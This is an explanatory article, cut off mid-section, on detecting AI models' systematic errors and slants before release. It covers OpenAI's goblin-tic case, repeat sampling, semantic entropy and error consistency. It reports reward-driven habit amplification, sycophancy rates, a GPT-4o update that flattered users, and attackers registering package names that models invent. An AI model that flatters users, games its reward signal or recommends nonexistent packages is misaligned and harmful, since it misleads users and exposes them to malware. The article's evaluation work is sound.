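# Identifying an AI model's systematic errors and slants before mass deployment

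## What a model's error signature is

Some mistakes made by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are one-offs, but others recur whenever the same kind of question comes up. A developer about to release a model to millions of people mostly needs to know about the recurring mistakes and the leanings and verbal habits that recur with them. An *error signature* is the whole pattern of such errors and leanings that one model shows and other models do not. Researchers look for it using statistics borrowed from psychology and educational testing, automated searches through model output, and replays of old conversations. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has documented one odd example from the first signs to the attempted fix.

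### The goblin case

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Even so, the absolute frequency of the words did not look alarming at the time.

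Mentions of "goblin" made a bigger jump with GPT-5.4, and there was now a clue to the cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, including "Nerdy", which had standing instructions to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

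The instructions explained part of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces many answers to a task, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

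Goblins also appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instructions present. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often during training. Developers then reuse some of that writing as examples for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

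OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows a text-character drawing that GPT-5.5 made for an OpenAI researcher, a unicorn that looks much more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI used Codex's standing instructions to tell the model to leave out goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

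This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it describes no experiment in which the company retrained the same model without the reward. The causal explanation is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the audit of the reward and the concentration in Nerdy responses both support it.

### Kinds of error

An *item* is one test question or case. A *random error* is a mistake that appears on some runs of an item but not on others, while a *systematic error* recurs when the same item, or the same kind of item, comes up again. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when someone uses a model's answers as data, random errors add noise, while systematic errors, such as always misclassifying one topic, skew the results in a predictable direction. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*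 (2026) treats systematic errors as the ones worth trying to fix, because they share a cause and one fix removes many of them. Random errors have no common cause, so a developer can only measure them and decide whether the rate is tolerable. The goblins had a common cause, but removing it did not get rid of them in GPT-5.5, because by then the habit was in the training data as well.

A *shared error* is a systematic error that many models make, while a *model-specific error* is one that only one model or model family makes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 calculation problems and found that even strong ones often use the textbook method when the conditions of the problem rule it out, sometimes against explicit instructions. A failure that several strong models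 share doesn't help tell them apart, but it harms users as much as a model-specific one.

Goblins are a *slant* rather than a wrong answer. A slant is a consistent lean in one direction on matters where there may be no agreed right answer, such as a political question or a choice between two qualified job applicants. A model's error signature includes both its slants and its model-specific errors.

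Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, turned much the same division into an equation. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales (how exciting a word is, how moral, how strongly people associate it with one gender) and repeated every rating five times. The rating that model $j$ gives word $i$ on repetition $k$ is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

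Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is what the models agree on about the word, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's own deviation on that word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is chance. Agreement accounted for 32.1% of the variance. The model's own deviations accounted for 16.9% on average, ranging from 4.8% on the pleasantness scale to 34.0% on the gender scale. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without such deviations, the same procedure attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them, so the result is not an artefact of the method. A model's deviations on 13 of the scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining one better than other models' deviations did.

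Word ratings have no right answers, so this is evidence of slants, not mistakes. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences also appear in how models behave in use.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Each token depends on all those before it, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

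In practice, a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question at temperature 0, though in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 answers from a large open model asked at temperature 0 about the physicist Richard Feynman. There were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

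The cause is that computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server changes the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. All 1,000 answers were the same when the software fixed the order of the additions.

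Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. If the rarer one had been false, a tester who asked once would almost certainly have missed it, and a tester who caught it would not have known how rare it was.

### Three tests for a suspected signature

One strange answer is weak evidence of an error signature. A suspected signature has to recur on fresh runs and when the prompt is reworded, and it has to be absent or weaker in other models.

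**Fresh runs.** In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, every question comes with two different sets of documents, which makes it possible to ask how far an error on the first version predicts an error on the second:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{2nd wrong} \mid \text{1st wrong})}{\Pr(\text{2nd wrong} \mid \text{1st right})}$$

If errors were independent from one version to the next, this risk ratio would be 1. It was 3.0 for Mistral's model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Google's Gemini. Ratios this high show that errors cluster on certain questions, but they don't establish what *MortarBench* concludes, that most of the errors come from consistent false beliefs and few from chance. Because questions differ in difficulty, chance errors can also produce a high ratio. A model that errs at random half the time on the hardest tenth of the questions, and 1% of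 the time on the rest, would have a ratio near 12 without any false beliefs. To find out whether a model always fails certain questions or fails them half the time, a tester has to run each one many times.

**Rewording.** A mistake can recur on every run and still depend on one phrase in the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded factual and mathematical questions, with each model set to always choose the most probable token. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of the questions were marked differently after rewording. In many cases, a model that had failed the original question answered a paraphrase correctly. Human annotators agreed in 92–98% of cases that the paraphrases asked the same thing as the originals, so changes in meaning can explain only part of these differences.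 Some failures that look systematic in a test with one wording therefore occur only with that wording.

Other failures change less when the samples are reworded. *PersistBench* (2026) tests chatbots that store facts about their users, and measures how often those facts leak into unrelated conversations or lead to sycophancy (unmerited flattery or agreement). On 50 reworded samples, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's leakage rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate stayed at 52%. Stable rates like these are good evidence of a general tendency but weaker evidence about any particular mistake, since Faghih and colleagues found that averages held steady while results on individual questions reversed.

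In the same samples, Gemini 3 Pro was sycophantic 100% of the time, before and after rewording, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2. Readers need the GPT-5.2 figure to tell whether the 100% rate is particular to Gemini or typical of chatbots in general.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs to communicate. It calls for comparing any count with text written for a similar purpose and audience, since technical terms, for example, repeat for good reason. By this standard the goblins only partly pass the third test, because OpenAI compared its own models and personalities with one another and its post contains no figures for competitors. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases.

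### Where the habits come from

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In later training, developers use example answers, human ratings and rewards to shape it into an assistant.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that pre-training with the usual objective produces errors even if the training text contains none. The proof relates writing answers to a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model that can write answers can also be used to judge them, and writing valid answers is in a sense harder, so whatever makes the judging unreliable also makes the writing unreliable. Developers generally pre-train on the same sort of objective, so different models may share errors from this source.

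Pre-training also leaves traces that differ between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models on each of two datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, and only the first was statistically significant. The same ordering appeared in a second pair of models, but all four models were small and are now old.

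Word choice seems to depend more on later training. Researchers had already listed 32 words that language models overuse compared with people, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 28 of them were more common in the assistant version of Meta's Llama model than in the version that had only been pre-trained. Chance also affects a model's character. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes training one small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, letting it set its own rewards. This produced 60 somewhat different characters, including a party loyalist and one that wrote hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would train a product that way.

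If these results hold for current models, a new release built on an old pre-trained model will probably keep its predecessor's reasoning biases, while its vocabulary and manner can change with each later round of training.

### One model, many users

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different human adviser the same question, and each adviser independently has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. About 500 people get a wrong answer, give or take a few dozen, and any of them who compares answers with a few others will probably find out. Now suppose all 10,000 ask one model that always gets the same 5% of questions wrong. The average accuracy is the same, but everyone gets a wrong answer to those questions, so comparing answers doesn't reveal the errors.

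The same arithmetic applies to slants and habits. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 tended to flatter users in every conversation it reached. A small bias in scoring job applicants can repeatedly shut out the same people. The effect on vocabulary is large enough to measure outside conversations with chatbots. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The habits have reached speech too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release.

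## Separating repeated mistakes from chance within one model

The basic way to tell systematic errors from random ones before release is *repeat sampling*, or asking the model the same question many times and counting the failures.

### Asking each item many times

The tester runs every item $K$ times, with a separate random seed for each run, and records the item's failure rate. A single run isn't enough to distinguish between two imaginary models, Random and Fixed, tested on 1,000 items. Random has a 10% chance of failing any item on any run, while Fixed fails the same 100 items every time and never fails the other 900. After one run, both have about 900 right answers.

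A second run does. Random fails a given item on both runs with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so about 10 items fail twice. For Fixed, 100 items fail twice. The difference also decides whether voting helps. If the tester takes the majority verdict of five runs, Random gets an item wrong only when at least three of the five fail, which has probability

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

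That leaves about 9 failures in 1,000 items. Fixed still has 100.

The same reasoning gives a measure for a whole benchmark. Let $p_i$ be the failure rate of item $i$, and let $Y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The variance of single-run results then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \operatorname{E}_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

The between-item part, $\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)$, is large when some items fail much more often than others, as they do when errors are systematic. The within-item part, $\operatorname{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]$, is large when the same item fails on some runs and passes on others. Both imaginary models have a total variance of 0.09, but all of Random's is within items and all of Fixed's is between them. The *intraclass correlation*, the between-item part divided by the total, is therefore 0 for Random and 1 for Fixed.

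With few runs, chance makes items look more different than they are. After five runs of Random, about 59% of the items would have no failures, 33% would have one and 7% would have two, even though they all have the same failure rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the estimated within-item variance, divided by the number of runs, from the variance of the observed rates.

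They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically judges each solution, and ran every problem five times with each of two prompts. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. On this benchmark, real models are much closer to Fixed than to Random.

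Repeated runs therefore do little to make a model's average score more precise. Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to separate repeated mistakes from chance, and that two or three runs are enough for that. They sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and few of their problems were of middling difficulty for the models. A higher temperature or more problems of middling difficulty would increase the share due to chance.

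However, two or three runs are too few to show whether a model fails a particular item consistently or by chance. A model that fails an item half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing it three times in a row. After fifteen failures in a row, its true success rate on the item could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level, and after fifty it could be as high as 6%. A tester with a limited budget can run every item two or three times and save the longer series for items the model failed at least once, though this will miss some items that it fails rarely.

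The intraclass correlation also fails for a model that gets every item wrong on every run, because that model has no variance of either kind even though all its errors are systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using *error-incoherence*, the share of total error that comes from variance. Its main analysis uses a logarithmic measure of error, but the arithmetic is easier with squared error, which splits each item's failure rate $p_i$ into a systematic part, $p_i^2$, and a random part, $p_i(1-p_i)$. For Random these are 0.01 and 0.09, so 90% of its error is incoherent. The share is 0% for both Fixed and the model that always fails.

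Hard questions are hard for most models, so large variation between questions does not mean that the errors are peculiar to one model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question, which cancels the difficulty that the two models share. In most pairs, more of the remaining noise came from chance variation in the answers than from lasting differences between the models on particular questions. A single run can therefore easily obscure errors specific to one model, and repeating runs helps much more with these comparisons than with one model's average score. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, comparing typical pairs of models question by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

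### Invented software packages

Programmers install other people's code in named packages from public registries, and models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested whether these invented names are flukes by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Results for all four models in this experiment peaked at these two extremes. If every name had the same chance of recurring, say 50%, ten out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand cases. Some invented names therefore recur almost every time and others almost never, and one response isn't enough to tell them apart.

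If a model repeatedly invents the same package name, an attacker can register that name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for the model to recommend it. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a demonstration by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli" instead of "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of these may have come from people who made the same mistake without a model's help.

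Newer models still invent software packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. Within about six months, somebody had registered roughly 1% of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. But Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the evidence on how often a model repeats an invented name still comes from the 2024 models.

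Churilov also corrected the study's earlier versions, which had marked some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that loads it, and the earlier versions had counted some of the names used in code as invented. Fixing this and other flaws, such as outdated lists of existing packages, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A marking mistake recurs on every run, just as a systematic error does, so repeat sampling can't separate the two. Someone has to use an independent source to check the items that always fail.

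### Why agreement among answers misses systematic errors

Counting failures requires an answer key, and for most of what users ask there is none. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error that need no key, and a popular one is disagreement among a model's own answers. *Self-consistency* is the share of a model's repeated answers to one item that agree with its most common answer. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and then measures how widely they spread over the groups:

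$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers to a question about a date divide five, three and two between different years, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten give the same year, it is 0, whether the year is right or wrong.

Detectors of this kind would work well on Random, because it also gives right answers to the questions it gets wrong. If Fixed gave the same wrong answer each time, the detectors would rate all 100 of its mistakes as perfectly safe. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such mistakes "stubborn hallucinations" and treats their consistency as a false signal of truth. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), measures of uncertainty suit errors that come from unstable reasoning, while comparing the answer with outside evidence is the most direct way to catch a firmly established false association.

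In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these detectors miss. For each question, they recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. This definition is strict, since one deviating answer makes an error count as inconsistent.

To see whether such errors persist as models grow, they tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. One possible reason is that larger models' answers vary less, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent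 ones. The counts don't show whether large and small models fail on the same questions, and all nine models are now old.

Tan and colleagues then tried several kinds of detectors on four models. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover all four models and both question sets.

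| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because all the samples agree on the errors in the left-hand column. It can even do worse than guessing, since some right answers vary in meaning and so look more suspicious than the errors. The probability that a model assigns to its own answer hardly separates self-consistent errors from right answers. A probe does better. It is a small classifier trained on examples marked right or wrong to predict errors from the numbers inside the model as it answers.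 But it also loses accuracy on self-consistent errors, especially when the training examples and test questions come from different datasets.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose consulting a second model. They feed it the first model's answer, train another probe on the second model's internal states, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This can work only if the second model doesn't have the same blind spots. In the pair they checked, only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent in the other. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that whether a prompt leads to confidently repeated errors depends on the model.

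Some of the improvement may come from using a bigger model. On science questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe of that model scored 0.825. A probe of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model alone scored 0.874, and combining the two raised the score only to 0.879. But a weaker second model also adds some information. A probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.813 alone, and combining it with the Qwen probe raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845. All the probes must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the method reduces the need for an answer key but doesn't remove it.

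### How far agreement predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency on harder questions and separated errors that recur under different people's prompts from those that don't. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course, called "runners" in the paper, each wrote prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each runner collected 50 answers per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 answers across all runners. Half of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options, and half from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

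For every set of 50 answers, Ding calculated the self-consistency and checked whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive but weak in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A correlation of 1 would mean that more agreement always went with being right, and 0 would mean no relation. Agreement was more informative in the mathematics competition than on GPQA for every model, probably because guesses coincide less often when there are a thousand possible answers than when there are four.

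The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on GPQA. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate, and when it reasoned step by step, its error rate in cases with at least 80% agreement fell to 28%. Ding suggests that later training can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but doesn't test this explanation.

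Current models are usually trained to reason at length before answering, but none of these was. Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models that do reason internally, using 48 GPQA questions and ten answers to each. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, was again the most consistent but not the most accurate. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but nothing in them suggests that models after GPT-4.1 are free of the problem.

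Fifty answers to one prompt show that an error recurs under that prompt. Several runners worked on the same questions with their own prompts, so Ding could also see which errors recurred across runners. The paper counts a question as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the answers agree and no more than 30% are right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the questions were confidently wrong for every runner who tried them, and 50% were confidently wrong for at least one. Sampling error alone can't easily explain the gap, because a question that is confidently wrong in one set of 50 answers will usually be confidently wrong in another set from the same prompt, unless it is close to the threshold. Differences between the runners' prompts are a more likely cause.

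The 28% figure probably overstates how many errors are built into the model. On average, only 2.5 runners tried each question under the same conditions, so "every runner" often means two or three people. A few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. Some of the agreement also comes from a preference for certain answer letters. The runners didn't record which version of each model they used. However, when Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version of each, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini but not more accurate.

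Agreement can still help decide how many answers to collect. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with no increase in errors. Self-consistency worked less well for deciding which questions to pass to a larger model. Sending every GPQA question to GPT-4.1 mini gave 40% accuracy, while passing low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36%.

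### Where an error lives

A mistake that recurs under one prompt may come from a false fact in the model or from something about the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) extends the variance split to three parts, for the item, the wording and the run. With $D$ for the item, $P$ for its wording and $Y$ for the result of a run, the split is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid D]) + \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid D,P] \mid D)] + \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid D,P)]$$

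A tester needs several wordings of each item, and several runs of each wording, to estimate all three. *Brittlebench* used one run per wording, so its estimate of the effect of wording includes any variation due to chance.

The share of errors that repeat depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that models made different kinds of errors on different question sets, even when overall accuracy was similar. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, most errors persisted from prompt to prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many more of them appeared with some prompts but not others, as they would if the models were guessing. This suggests different remedies, since a model that repeats a widespread myth needs correcting, while one that guesses may only need to say it doesn't know.

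Rewording a question is still a mild test, because the task stays the same. In a 2025 workshop paper, *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o's mistakes persisted when they changed a prompt's phrasing or language. But the results were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. For example, a model might place one city north of another, but give latitudes that imply the opposite.

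These results make two simple explanations less likely. If a mistake survives translation, it can't depend on particular words in the prompt, because the translated prompt contains almost none of them. If it disappears when the task changes, the model probably doesn't draw every answer from a single false record. Wolfram and Schein infer that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect one universal model of the world. A more cautious reading is that the right information is present but only some kinds of question retrieve it. Tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much chance affects the answers, so a firm conclusion would require many runs of each kind of prompt on more than one model.

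*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes *confabulation*, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge, from a *semantic illusion*, in which a model answers wrongly even though it can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. A semantic illusion can be a chance error or the result of a wording that always fails, so a tester still has to run each version of the question several times to tell which it is.

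Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models classified more than 75% of the names from their own output correctly. These models could often reject a name they had recommended while writing code, so in many cases the error arose during code writing and did not reflect a general tendency to classify the package as real. The fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names as valid. The experiment drew its invented names at random from all those the models had produced, so it doesn't show that names that recur every time are as easy to reject as names that appear only once.

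A model may answer a direct question about a fact correctly but get the fact wrong whenever it comes up during another task, so a developer who asks only direct questions can miss the error. Further training may also correct the answer to one kind of question, however it is worded, but leave the same mistake in place elsewhere. A developer who retests only that kind of question might wrongly conclude that the repair has worked.

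## Measuring whether two models fail on the same questions

Repeated runs can show that a model nearly always fails an item, but a tester has to compare it with other models to see whether they fail it too. *Error consistency*, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), measures how much more often two models are both right or both wrong than their accuracies alone predict. Raw counts of shared failures or matching results can mislead, because two inaccurate models share many failures by chance and two accurate models agree on most items simply by being right.

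### Calculating error consistency

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, that each gets 900 right, and that they fail together on 60.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

The *observed agreement* is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{860 + 60}{1000} = 0.92$$

The *expected agreement* is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, both are right with probability $a_1a_2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, so

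$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$$

Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they fail exactly the same questions. A negative κ means they agree less often than chance predicts, but κ can't fall far below zero when the models are accurate. If A and B had no failures in common, their κ would be only −0.11.

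Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, κ can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result. In this reading, B copies A's result on each question, right or wrong, with probability 0.56, and otherwise is right 90% of the time regardless of A. B would then copy about 56 of A's 100 failures and fail on about 4 more by chance, which gives the 60 in the table. This is only a way to interpret κ, since neither model has to have learned anything from the other.

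This interpretation no longer holds when the accuracies differ. If B were only 70% accurate, it would fail 300 questions. Even if these included all 100 of A's failures, κ would be only 0.41. If only one model makes mistakes, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they make different mistakes. Klein and colleagues solve this by choosing test items that the reference model (or person) gets right half the time, which makes κ equal the copying probability whatever the other model's accuracy.

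Chance errors also lower κ. The expected κ between two runs of the same model is that model's intraclass correlation, which had a median of 0.74 in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If A and B were both that repeatable, a κ of 0.56 between single runs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 between their underlying failure rates on each question. A tester can run each model twice and calculate κ within each model as well as between them, to avoid mistaking chance errors for a real difference between the models.

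### Image classifiers and people

Psychologists and doctors had used the κ formula since 1960 to measure how much two people agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied it to right and wrong answers in *Beyond accuracy*, to test whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do. Two systems can reach the same accuracy by different methods, but systems that use the same method should find the same images hard.

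People and networks classified the same images into 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. Some images were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and a standard network, ResNet-50. The networks resembled one another much more closely. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks with quite different designs, one 18 layers deep and the other 121.

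A κ near zero is evidence against a shared method, but a high κ doesn't establish one, because two systems can fail the same items for different reasons. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) rewrites the formula to show that the excess agreement in κ is twice the covariance between two records of right and wrong answers, so κ measures how far the same items are difficult for both systems. In its tests of how people group separate visual elements into wholes, the strongest current models reach a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, which is higher than the average between two people. The task is too different from the one in 2020 to show how much models have changed.

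### How precise the score is

Until recently, researchers often reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one by *bootstrapping*: they draw a new set of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. With 400 items, the interval is about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the difference that earlier work found between people and machines.

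Intervals are wider for very accurate models because there are fewer failures to compare. In the example of A and B, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.64, even with 1,000 questions. With few questions and accuracies near 100%, bootstrapped values are also biased downward, because some redrawn sets contain no failures by one of the models and so give a κ of 0. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 75%, and advise against going above 90%. Current models score too high on many older benchmarks, so a developer may need to write harder questions before comparing errors.

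Klein and colleagues then recalculated the results of two well-known comparisons between vision models and people. One had ranked 52 models by their κ with human observers, and every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. In the other, a benchmark called Brain-Score, the top model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Checking whether intervals overlap is a conservative test, because all the models classified the same images and comparing two models directly would cancel some of the shared noise. The order was also fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones. The main finding still held, that people resembled one another more than any model resembled them. The method can therefore detect large differences, but a developer whose model has a κ of 0.50 with one rival and 0.55 with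 another shouldn't conclude that the second is more similar.

### Counting which wrong answer a model gives

κ has two limitations when applied to language models. One is that it ignores which wrong answers the models give. Two models that fail exactly the same 100 questions on a multiple-choice test have a κ of 1, even if they never choose the same wrong option.

The formula also ignores probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models are almost identical, but κ counts this as a disagreement. If one model gives them 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, κ counts this as agreement.

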